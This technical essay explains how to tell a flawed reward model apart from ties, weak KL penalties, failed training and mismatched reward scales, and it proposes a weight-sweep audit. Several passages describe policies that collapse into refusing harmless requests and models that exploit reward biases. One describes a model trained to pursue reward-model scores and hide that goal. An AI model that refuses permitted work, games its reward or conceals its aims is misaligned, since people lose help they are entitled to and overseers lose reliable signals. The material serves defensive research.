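A reward can measure its intended quality accurately and still lead to poor outputs. The joke about scaring a crocodile with a big hat was bad advice, but helpfulness had no weight at that endpoint. The image generator that removed backgrounds to shrink its files did produce smaller files. To check for this, a developer can show raters the endpoint's output beside an ordinary one and ask only about the quality the reward is meant to measure. If the raters' judgments match the reward's scores, the developer needs to add a second reward but can leave the first unchanged. If the raters see no difference where the reward clearly favours one output, the reward is wrong.

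Raters need a "no difference" option, because a forced choice between two harmless replies records noise or some other preference. The instructions should mention only the quality being tested, unlike Anthropic's, which also penalised evasiveness. Raters should judge the endpoint's own outputs, because a scorer can match human judgments on three quarters of ordinary comparisons and still be wrong about most of an optimised policy's outputs.

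### Ties at a weight of zero

When one reward has all the weight, the others don't affect which response is optimal. Suppose a safety reward gives both a direct answer and a refusal a score of 1, while a helpfulness reward gives them 0.9 and 0. With all the weight on safety, both responses are optimal, although the direct answer dominates the refusal. The refusal is only weakly Pareto optimal, which Miettinen defines as having no alternative that is better on every objective. It meets this definition because no response scores higher than it on safety.

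Any positive weight on helpfulness breaks the tie. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) gives the general rule that if all the weights are positive, the response with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto optimal. A response that dominated it would score at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher. At a safety weight of 0.95, the direct answer gets 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995 and the refusal gets 0.95.

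Outside machine learning, a common precaution is lexicographic optimisation, which maximises the first objective, then maximises the second among the solutions that tie on the first, and so on. GAMS's *epscm.gms*, a program for tracing Pareto fronts, does this when it computes the best solution for each single objective. Mavrotas and Florios (2013), in *An improved version of the augmented epsilon-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*, get a similar effect in one step by maximising

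f₁ + ε · (S₂/r₂ + S₃/(10 r₃) + …), with ε between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

Here S₂ is the amount by which the second objective exceeds a required minimum, and r₂ is that objective's range. Each later objective counts a tenth as much as the one before it.

With a KL penalty, tied responses keep their reference odds, so a tie alone doesn't make a rare refusal common. A small second weight also has only a weak effect on those odds unless the KL coefficient β is small. With 5% of the weight on helpfulness, the odds of the direct answer against the refusal grow by a factor of exp(0.045/β), which is about 2.5 at β = 0.05 and 90 at β = 0.01. Ties are harmful mainly when something else pushes the policy towards refusing and the reward doesn't counteract it. This is the most likely explanation for the refusals of Ball and Haupt's smallest model.

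Training at safety weights of 1.0 and 0.95 helps distinguish refusals caused by a tie in the safety reward from those caused by a flaw in it. At 0.95, refusals caused by a tie should become much rarer, while those caused by a flaw should mostly remain. In the worked example at the start, where the safety reward was flawed, refusals fall only from 78% to 59%. The test can miss small flaws, because at 0.95 the refusal keeps the higher weighted sum only if its lead on safety is more than a nineteenth of its deficit on helpfulness. Scoring both responses with the safety reward alone shows whether the refusal has a small lead or is exactly tied. Exact ties are common with rules that return 0 or 1 and rare with neural networks.

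### Text unlike the reward model's training data

With a weak KL penalty (a small β), the policy can produce text so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores mean little. Watching how the bad outputs appear as β falls is more informative than checking whether they disappear as β rises, because a larger β also suppresses bad outputs caused by flaws in how the reward model scores ordinary text.

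The refusal in the worked example starts at odds of 1 to 15 against a direct answer and has an undeserved lead of 0.2 points. Suppose that a piece of gibberish starts at one to a million and has a lead of 1, because the reward model extrapolates badly. The tilting formula then gives these odds:

| β | Refusals per good answer | Gibberish per good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.022 |
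| 0.05 | 3.6 | 485 |

The refusals appear at every β and become steadily more common as β falls. The gibberish is almost absent at β = 0.2 but makes up nearly all the output at 0.05. Such a sudden increase suggests that the reward is wrong on unfamiliar text, although a fluent response that was initially rare would increase just as suddenly if the reward overrated it enough. A developer can also rescore samples from the reference policy. If refusals already score higher than good answers in those samples, the error affects ordinary text, and a stronger penalty would only hide it.

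In both cases the reward gives too high a score to something bad, so whether only the first counts as a flawed reward is partly a matter of definition. The remedies differ, though, because a larger β may be enough to keep out gibberish, while the refusals need new comparisons. When training has no KL penalty, as with Ba and colleagues' image generators, one would vary the learning rate or the number of steps instead of β.

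### Training that fails to raise the score

An endpoint policy shows what the reward favours only if training worked. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Their reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. The syntax score averages 16 checks, such as whether every branching point has a matching point where the branches rejoin. The readability score, which they call pragmatic quality, averages 15 measures of size and complexity. The semantic score averages seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram. An invalid diagram gets a total reward of −1.

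The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on example diagrams. They tested each policy on 105 descriptions and computed the three scores only on valid diagrams.

| Training | Syntax | Readability | Semantic quality | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
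| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on semantic quality | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

With 60% of the weight on syntax, the policy scored 0.662 on syntax, compared with 0.926 for equal weights. In the other model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the same change in weights made no significant difference (0.881 against 0.888).

The broken Llama diagrams get low syntax scores, as they should, so the syntax score is working correctly. Checking whether the total reward rose would have been misleading here. With invalid diagrams counted as −1, the syntax-weighted reward rose from −0.39 before reinforcement learning to 0.32 after it, mostly because more diagrams were valid. But the equal-weight policy gets 0.81 on the same syntax-weighted reward, so training failed to find a much better policy that was achievable.

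This suggests a stricter check, scoring every policy in a sweep under every weighting. If another policy beats an endpoint on the endpoint's own reward, the endpoint's outputs are poor evidence about that reward. With a KL penalty, one would have to subtract it before comparing, but Rombach and colleagues' training objective doesn't include one.

The researchers suggest that the heavier weight on syntax made training depend on syntax differences between the four diagrams sampled for each description, and that these differences were too small to be a useful guide. Chance could also have played a large part. The researchers implemented the equal-weight reward in two ways that should be equivalent, and the resulting Llama policies scored 0.926 and 0.869 on syntax. When they skipped the initial fine-tuning, one of the two equal-weight runs ended at 0.664, almost exactly where the syntax-weighted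 run had ended. So the collapse can happen with equal weights, and with one run per setting it is hard to say how much the weights contributed.

Cross-scoring also changes how to interpret another result from Rombach and colleagues. When invalid diagrams earned 0 instead of −1, Qwen produced nearly the same simple diagram for every description, which they compare to reward hacking. On the reward that gives invalid diagrams 0, this policy averages 0.75 and the Qwen policy trained with the −1 penalty averages 0.76. The gap is small, but it suggests that training had settled on a convenient template that wasn't the best way to score.

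Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, describe one way such training can stall. GRPO and similar methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and calculate

advantage = (score − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If three of six answers are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all six are wrong, they score the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened with 56% of the maths prompts when the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model. Their method also compares average scores between prompts, so the model can still learn from a prompt with only wrong answers. It raised the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 55.8% to 60.4%, but did about one point worse than GRPO on a smaller model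 specialised in maths.

A side experiment shows how stalled training can look like a flawed reward. A model with half a billion parameters received 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 for anything else. It learned the format within 40 steps, but it couldn't find right answers, and on most prompts learning stopped there. A right answer would have received ten times as much reward, but someone who saw only the well-formatted wrong answers might think the reward overvalued format. A developer can check for this by scoring a good response written by a person or a stronger model. If it scores higher than the policy's own response, the reward isn't what is keeping the policy from improving.

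When several rewards are summed, the training signal can vanish even when the responses differ. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two responses earn a point from one reward and a third earns a point from another. All three total 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero.

### Rewards on different scales

Two rewards with equal weights can have very unequal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A policy trained on this total is close to an endpoint of the front, even though its equal weights nominally put it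 in the middle.

Suppose two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a response is two standard deviations above average on the first and one below average on the second. Relative to the average response, its total is 2 − 5 = −3, so training makes it less likely. If each reward is first divided by its own standard deviation, the total is 2 − 1 = +1, and training makes it more likely. MO-GRPO rescales rewards this way within each group of samples, so two uncorrelated rewards have the same correlation with the advantage, 0.71.

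GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the total reward doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that a large-scale reward can also dominate this divisor. The division can still help a small reward across prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the trained models used the correct format 76% of the time on average with the division and 0% without it, probably because when all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, dividing by the small spread in their total rewards magnifies the differences in format.

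Ichihara and colleagues tested how scale affects translation when accuracy and readability are weighted equally. In Llama's translations into Japanese, GRPO raised readability, the score that varied more, from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was just a simplified version of the English sentence, but it scored 0.99 for readability. Rescaling prevented this, but scale can't be the whole explanation, because English text shouldn't get a nearly perfect score for Japanese readability.

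The experiments with Chinese help separate the two causes. The researchers trained with and without rescaling, then corrected the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with the original model's translations.

| Training | Output not in Chinese | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
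| GRPO with rescaling | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO with corrected reward | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO with both | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Either change alone repaired the translations. But rescaling only reduces the influence of the readability reward, so the flaw would probably return if that reward had all the weight. Rescaling can also amplify noise when a reward gives nearly the same score to every response, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation.

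To check whether scale matters in a particular sweep, a developer can multiply each reward's weight by its standard deviation on the reference policy's samples, then retrain with rescaled rewards at the same nominal weights. When one reward has all the weight, its scale relative to the other rewards no longer matters, but its scale relative to the KL penalty does. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, unless the training method normalises scores.

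Changing a reward's weight may have little effect even when the rewards are on the same scale. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model earned one point for a correct maths answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard benchmark by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the limit was much easier to meet than the correctness requirement. Changing the weight had a steadier effect once only correct answers could earn the length point.

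### Changing one feature at a time

Ruling out other causes makes a flaw in the reward more likely but doesn't show what the flaw is. To confirm a suspected flaw, one can take a response, edit only the suspect feature, and check whether the reward changes while human judgement stays the same. The test doesn't involve a policy, so ties, β, failed training and the scales of other rewards can't affect the result.

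For a reward model trained on comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a difference in score into a predicted win rate, which can be compared with people's choices. If an edit raises the score by 0.5, the edited version should win 62% of comparisons. If people choose it only half the time, the reward overvalues the feature. The size of the score change also indicates whether the flaw could explain the endpoint. At β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by about 148. An advantage of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.1, so a flaw that small can't be the explanation and something else must be responsible.

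A method like the one used in the experiments on padding, hedging and vagueness could help settle whether HPS favours garish colours. One would raise the saturation of a finished picture, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the change in its HPS score with people's ratings. Refusals are harder to test this way because turning an answer into a refusal changes almost everything in it. The closest substitute is to score matched pairs, as Tanwar and Atanasova did with safe questions that sound dangerous.

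Edits can have side effects. A longer version of an answer may contain a new mistake, and a rewritten sentence may read better, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues had the same model write both versions. If raters share the reward's bias, for example towards flattery, comparing the reward with their judgements won't expose it. Where a claim can be checked, its accuracy is a better standard than raters' preferences.

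The table applies these tests to the cases. It leaves out the answer that listed superpowers and said goodbye, because without its scores several explanations remain possible.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Test | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quality | Raters agree with the reward about its own quality | Ask raters about that quality alone | Crocodile joke; pictures without backgrounds |
| Tie | Good and bad responses score the same; bad ones become rarer at a weight of 0.95 | Compare weights of 1.0 and 0.95 | Probably the smallest model trained on a safety classifier |
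| Weak KL penalty | Unfamiliar text takes over suddenly as β falls | Vary β; rescore the reference policy's samples | Possibly the image generator that collapsed after 1,200 steps on HPS |
| Failed training | Another policy or a human-written response scores higher on the same reward | Score all policies under all weightings | Syntax-weighted Llama; the model that stopped answering questions it could solve |
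| Unequal scales | Bad outputs become rarer when each reward is rescaled | Retrain with rescaled rewards | "Translations" left in English, together with a real flaw |
| Flawed reward | The score changes with one feature and human judgement doesn't | Edit that feature alone | Vague answers; padded maths answers |

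## How a systematic weight sweep could work as an audit

Editing one feature of a response can confirm a flaw in a reward model only after someone suspects it. A weight sweep could help developers find possible flaws to test. They would train policies under many weight vectors, compare the outputs, and trace odd behaviour back to a reward.

No published study appears to have tested a weight sweep as an audit. The closest is *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), in which a "Hacker" policy learns to exploit a frozen reward model while an "Auditor" learns to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Like training at an endpoint of the Pareto front, this method deliberately optimizes a policy against a reward model, but it doesn't vary any reward weights. The audit described here is therefore a proposal, though researchers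 have tested many of its parts separately.

### Setting up the runs

The rewards need a common scale before their weights can be compared. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, subtracts the prompt's average score from each response's score, and divides by the reward's typical standard deviation within a prompt. These constants should stay fixed for the whole sweep so that scores from different policies remain comparable. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead scales each reward linearly to roughly 0 to 1. That is simpler, but if the range comes from the highest and lowest scores, a few extreme responses can stretch it and reduce that reward's influence.

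On the common scale, β means the same thing at every endpoint. If one response's reward is a standard deviation higher than another's, the tilting formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 (mild optimisation), 28 at β = 0.3, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1 (severe optimisation).

Mixtures need a further correction. If K rewards are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of 1/√K, or 0.45 for five rewards. At the same β, training therefore optimizes the mixture less strongly than an endpoint, and the middle of the front looks healthier for that reason alone. Dividing each weighted sum by its standard deviation on the reference policy's responses removes this difference.

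The sweep uses four kinds of weight vector:

| Weights | Number for K rewards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One reward alone | K | Find what the reward favours when nothing opposes it |
| One reward at 0.95, the others sharing 0.05 | K | Help distinguish a tie from a flaw |
| One reward left out, the others equal | K | Find what the reward was holding back |
| Equal weights and four other mixtures | 5 | Find flaws that several rewards share |

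*HERALD* (2026) gives a reason for leaving rewards out one at a time. It audits rewards for language models that search and cite sources. These rewards combine terms such as answer correctness, citation format and tool cost, so a high score for the answer can make up for a broken search record. Comparing the basic reward only with a large set of extra checks can't show whether one check would have been enough, or whether some of the penalties cancel each other out. A sweep that compares only endpoints with the full mixture has the same limitation.

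The developer should choose the four other mixtures deliberately. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* that randomly drawn weights can be close together, and that even very different weights can lead separate training runs to similar policies. Two near-identical policies therefore don't prove that the weights are unimportant, because training may have got stuck.

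Each setting also needs several random seeds, say three. Two supposedly equivalent runs by Rombach and colleagues differed enough that someone with only one run per setting could easily have attributed the difference to the weights.

### Why endpoints alone are not enough

Some flaws appear only in the middle of a front. In an invented example, a user makes a borderline request, and the reference policy is equally likely to give a full answer, a refusal or a vague answer that is neither useful nor safe. The helpfulness reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.8, and the harmlessness reward scores them 0, 1 and 0.8. Both rewards badly overrate the vague answer, but at β = 0.05 it makes up only 2% of responses at either endpoint, because another response scores higher. With equal weights, the vague answer scores 0.8 and the other two score 0.5, so it makes up 99.5% of responses. This calculation leaves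 out the correction for the spread of the sum, which would make the vague answer even more common. The worst answer that He and colleagues printed, the one about enchantments and crocodiles, also came from equal weights.

Endpoint runs can also give the wrong idea of how far a policy can safely raise each reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small and already old model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the line and the reference reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. The gold measure was an average of other automatic metrics for the quality and diversity of the wording.

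The researchers first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak the "proxy point" because the reward stops being a useful proxy beyond it. They then fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both rewards, and its highest point differed from the two separate proxy points. So the level at which one reward stops tracking quality depends on the level of the other.

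The surface came from the same single-reward runs, none of which had reached the surface's peak, so the peak was a prediction. The researchers tested it by training new policies to reach chosen values of both rewards and stay there. Policies aimed at the joint peak did better than policies aimed at the separate proxy points or at targets 10% above or below them. This is decent evidence that the point moves, though only for two rewards, one small model and an automatic gold measure.

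A reward that looks safe up to some score at its endpoint may need a lower limit in a mixture, or may tolerate a higher one, so the developer also has to measure gold scores for the mixtures. Repeated runs help locate the limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reused the method with a single learned reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative value.

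### From outputs to a confirmed flaw

The reference policy and every policy in the sweep answer the same prompts. These should cover separate topics, because a bias can be specific to one of them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that a leading reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts. The set should also include safe questions that sound dangerous, unanswerable questions, and questions in which the user states an opinion.

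Automatic measures can then track the traits that past reward models have distorted:

| Trait | Measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per answer, compared with the reference policy on the same prompt |
| Refusal | Share of requests refused, counted separately for harmless and dangerous ones |
| Hedging | Expressions of doubt and added caveats, counted separately |
| Stated confidence | How sure the answers sound, compared with how often they are right |
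| Agreement with the user | How often the answer changes when the user states an opinion |
| Diversity | How much 30 answers to the same prompt differ |

These measures can detect only what someone thought to list. Few people would have listed triple spaces between words, which the same reward model favoured on some topics. Human raters should therefore read a sample of the outputs, mixed in random order with outputs from the reference policy, without knowing the weights. They should describe anything odd in their own words before judging the quality that each reward is supposed to measure.

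A language model can do some of this reading. Gupta and colleagues had one compare pairs of answers in both orders and counted a verdict only if both orders gave the same one. But a model may share the bias under investigation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted flaws, the instruction-following policy that learned to praise its own answers scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. The policy trained without the flaw was much better at the actual task but scored only 8.5.

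Any suspicious result then goes through the tests that separate a flawed reward from ties, failed training and other causes. In the last test, the developer edits one feature, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a useful standard for this step. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model's scores contradicted a clear human preference and the bias also passes a test with edits in both directions. The developer should use new prompts for this confirmation, because suspected biases often fail to replicate. After Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had screened their candidates on held-out data and by hand, only 10 of 17 passed a strict statistical test on unseen data for both the reward model's preference for the feature and the judge's preference against it.

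After repairing the reward, the developer should rerun at least that reward's endpoint and the mixtures. Penalising one bias can strengthen another, and good scores on a fixed set of test responses don't guarantee that a policy trained against the repaired reward will behave well.

### What a sweep costs

A full grid in steps of 0.1 contains every way of sharing ten tenths among K rewards, which is

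(K + 9)! / (10! · (K − 1)!)

weight vectors. The proposed design needs only 3K + 5.

| Rewards | Full grid | Proposed weight vectors | Runs with three values of β and three seeds | Reduced schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 14 | 126 | 38 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 20 | 180 | 60 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 35 | 315 | 115 |

Under the reduced schedule, the developer runs only the endpoints at every β and seed, and runs each of the other weight vectors once. If one of those single runs looks odd, the developer repeats it before drawing conclusions. For comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to locate the proxy points of two rewards.

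Reading the outputs also takes a long time. A sweep over five rewards with 20 weight vectors and three values of β has 60 combinations. Reading 50 outputs from each means reading 3,000, which takes one rater 100 hours at two minutes per output. Fifty outputs may also be too few to reveal a rare defect. A defect in 2% of outputs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once among 50 outputs and a 98% chance among 200.

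Most of this work is done only once for a set of rewards, but each repair requires repeating some of it. A developer who trains a large policy only once is unlikely to train it 60 more times for an audit, so versions of the audit that need less compute matter.

### Scoring one pool of samples under every weighting

The version of the sweep that takes the least compute requires no training. The developer samples, say, 64 responses to each of 500 prompts from the reference policy and scores each response once with every reward. With five rewards, that makes 160,000 scores. Any weighted sum can then be calculated from these scores, so testing all 1,001 weight vectors in the grid takes hardly more compute than testing one.

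The first of two ways to use the pool is to apply the tilting formula, as Aouad and colleagues did, giving each response a share proportional to exp(score/β). This estimates what an ideally trained policy would write, but the estimate depends on very few responses when β is small. Suppose one response in a pool of 64 scores 0.2 higher than the others, which all tie. At β = 0.05, its share is 46%, and the pool is equivalent to only about 4.5 equally weighted samples. At β = 0.02, its share is 99.7%.

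Zhang (2026) tested a related idea in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using a reward for writing computer programs. A program earned the reward by passing about three tests per task, and Zhang used roughly 105 extra tests per task as a stricter standard. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to be the ones where the model collected more undeserved reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The same pattern held in two other model families.

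The result supports scoring a pool first, but it depended on having a stricter standard available. That standard was also imperfect. In a later check, only about 48% of the rewards it had marked as undeserved were confirmed to have gone to wrong programs. The flaw also did little damage, since policies trained on the stricter tests were only 0.2 percentage points better on held-out tasks after 400 training steps. Zhang concludes that the audit measures exposure to a flaw and not the eventual harm.

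A pool also can't contain behaviour that the reference policy doesn't produce. This hardly mattered in Zhang's experiment, because the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs and the share of undeserved reward didn't grow during training. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short.

### Best-of-n

The other way to use the pool is to keep the highest-scoring response under each weighting, which is best-of-n. There is a simple limit on how far this moves from the reference policy. Rank the reference policy's responses by score and let u be the share that score below a given response. That response comes out on top of n samples if the other n − 1 all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

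KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties lower the divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound. At n = 64, that bound is 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy much further.

The factor also can't exceed n, so a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times appears at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, however high its reward. Best-of-64 would almost never produce the gibberish that took over an invented policy at β = 0.05 in the comparison of causes.

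Best-of-n can also exaggerate a flaw, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose refusals make up 5% of the reference policy's responses and score 0.001 above everything else. Best-of-64 would select a refusal 96% of the time, while training with β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of refusing by only 1.02. More generally, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows in a small exact example that the location of a scoring error determines which behaviour is favoured by training, selecting outputs and revising prompts. An audit therefore needs to check how far a suspicious best-of-n response outscores the alternatives.

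### Interpolated and weight-conditioned models

Rewarded soups average the parameters of the endpoint policies, so they need only one training run per reward. In Rame and colleagues' tests on two summarisation tasks, the averaged models traced the front about as well as policies trained separately at each weighting. By their measure, in which lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained policies.

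The method depends on the endpoint policies' parameters staying close together, which is least likely with the small values of β that best expose a flaw. It could also miss flaws in the middle of the front. In the invented example with the borderline request, one endpoint policy mostly answers in full and the other mostly refuses. Averaging their parameters may not produce the vague answer that both rewards overrate, although a direct run at equal weights would.

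Weight-conditioned models, such as He and colleagues' MOC, take the reward weights in the prompt and so need only one training run for the whole sweep. Gupta and colleagues' weight-conditioned model did well at eleven weightings on both the HH-RLHF data and Reddit summaries. But policies trained separately on a single objective scored higher on that objective's reward, so the conditioned model's endpoints were less extreme and might not reveal a flaw that appears only under strong optimisation.

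Results also depended on how the training weights were distributed. On HH-RLHF, when most of the weights were near the extremes, the model gave either helpful or harmless responses and couldn't balance the two. On the summaries, when most of the weights were near the middle, responses clustered around one point of the front. Someone auditing such a model might blame the rewards for the model's failure to respond to the weights.

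Mukherjee and colleagues train several policies together, five by default, as separate output layers on one shared network. The training objective rewards them for covering different parts of the front, which prevents near-duplicates. But the policies learn by imitating existing responses, with more emphasis on high-scoring ones, so they are unlikely to discover new ways to exploit a reward.

A developer could combine these methods by scoring a pool under the full grid, reading the winning responses, and choosing the four extra mixtures where the winners change abruptly or look worst. The endpoints would still need ordinary training runs, because only training lets the policy search for responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

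### Abrupt changes in more capable policies

A sweep with small policies may miss a flaw that only larger policies can exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and diabetes treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. For five of the nine, larger agents earned less of the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

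In one traffic simulation, a car was joining a busy highway. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation, the reward measured average speed rather than short commutes. Smaller agents slowed the other traffic slightly and merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, while the waiting car never got anywhere. The smaller agents' behaviour gave no sign that larger ones would stop the car.

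Pan and colleagues' table also shows which kinds of flaw lowered the true reward. Four of the nine rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights, and only one of these lowered it. The other five used a different measure, left out a penalty or covered only part of the road network, and four of them lowered it. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a developer should worry more about what each reward measures than about the exact weights.

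The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by measuring how much their choices differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. One detector scored 88.9% on one task but 45.2% on another, where guessing would score 50%. Every detector they report in detail scored below 60% on at least one task. Measuring how far an agent differs from a trusted one is therefore a poor substitute for examining what the agent does.

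Later work on language models has found the same gap between proxy and goal, but capability has a less regular effect. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning reliably raised the reward the agents could observe, while their performance on a hidden safety measure stalled or fell. In Ball and Haupt's experiments, however, the smallest model was the one that collapsed into refusals. Capability can help a policy either exploit a flaw or find a good response that scores just as well.

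The point at which hacking appears within a run varies too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that solve problems legitimately for a while and then go back to hacking. A policy sampled during the legitimate phase would pass the audit. Hacking resumed sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, and with easier problems, one of the two models never resumed it. Wang and colleagues' policies sometimes took hundreds of steps to start exploiting a planted flaw, whereas the undeserved reward in Zhang's runs was at its long-run level almost from the first step.

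The sweep should therefore save checkpoints throughout training. It should also include the largest policy the developer intends to train, at least for the endpoints, because a clean result at one size is weak evidence about the next size up. A smaller policy is useful for comparison, though each extra size adds another set of runs.

### Testing the audit with planted flaws

To find out whether a sweep works, researchers would have to test it on rewards with known flaws. One team would add biases to some rewards and leave others alone. A second team, not told which rewards were biased, would run the sweep and report which reward they suspect, which feature it overvalues, and how confident they are. The main results would be the share of planted flaws they find, the share they trace to the right reward, and the number of false alarms.

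The planted flaws should differ in size and in how often the reference policy already shows the rewarded behaviour. Some should affect one reward and others two at once, to test whether the mixtures are worth running. The test also needs decoys, which are sound rewards whose endpoints look bad for another reason, such as a tie or a failed training run. Without decoys, a team that blamed the reward for every bad output would get a perfect score.

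Evidence on recall is limited. Six of the eight biases that Wang and colleagues planted in rubric rewards led to visible hacking (75%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93%. The same rate with 40 planted flaws would narrow it to 60% to 86%. An auditor who relies on the trained policies' outputs would do no better than these figures, because Wang and colleagues knew what to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also planted biases to check how many their automated search could recover, but that search examines the reward model directly and trains no policies.

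The sweep could produce many false alarms. Six traits, 20 weight vectors and three values of β give 360 comparisons with the reference policy. If nothing were wrong and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 18 comparisons would still look significant. The team should set a stricter threshold before the sweep, then count false alarms before and after the confirmation step.

Counting false alarms requires care, because a reward without a planted flaw may have a natural one. An alarm about such a reward is false only if editing the suspected feature fails to confirm a flaw. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of their own experiments, which is that a gold reward model can show where a proxy departs from the gold scores but not where those scores depart from what people want. Tests with planted flaws have the same limit, since they measure departures from the reward the researchers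 started with.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because a fixed bonus for a particular phrase is simpler than a bias that a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. A more realistic test would plant the flaw in the preference data, for example by reversing some labels so that vague answers win more often, and then train the reward model as usual.

Some learned behaviour may not be visible in ordinary outputs. Anthropic researchers (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to pursue whatever it believed reward models score highly and to hide that goal. Simple methods that used only the model's outputs didn't uncover it, although one internal feature was active when the model exploited a reward model's biases. Ordinary reward training doesn't deliberately teach concealment, so this case is harder than most sweeps would face. Testing the audit on a few models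 trained this way could measure how much it misses by relying on outputs alone.

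## How a sweep compares with other ways of finding reward flaws

A weight sweep looks for flaws by training policies and examining what they write. Several published methods instead use a reward model's scores or the records of one training run. These methods need much less compute and, unlike the sweep, already have results.

### Proposing biases and testing them with edits

The automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, which found the preference for triple spaces, needs only a reward model's inputs and outputs. For each of 20 topics, a language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other language models then test each feature using pairs of responses edited to differ in that feature, as in the experiments on vagueness. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers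 the version with it in fewer than half of the pairs. The search keeps the features closest to the Pareto front of these two measures, generates variations on them, and repeats.

The search found the triple spaces by trying variations on a typo that happened to appear in one sampled response. It first tried spelling errors and then repeated words, both of which lowered the score. It then tried extra spacing and finally triple spaces, which raised the score by an average of 0.41 points, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

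A more worrying bias appeared on questions about made-up events, where the reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official without a source. The researchers then tested a broader feature they had written themselves, which was whether an answer gave specific but false details about the event. Such details raised the score by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 93% under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred answers containing them only 16% of the time.

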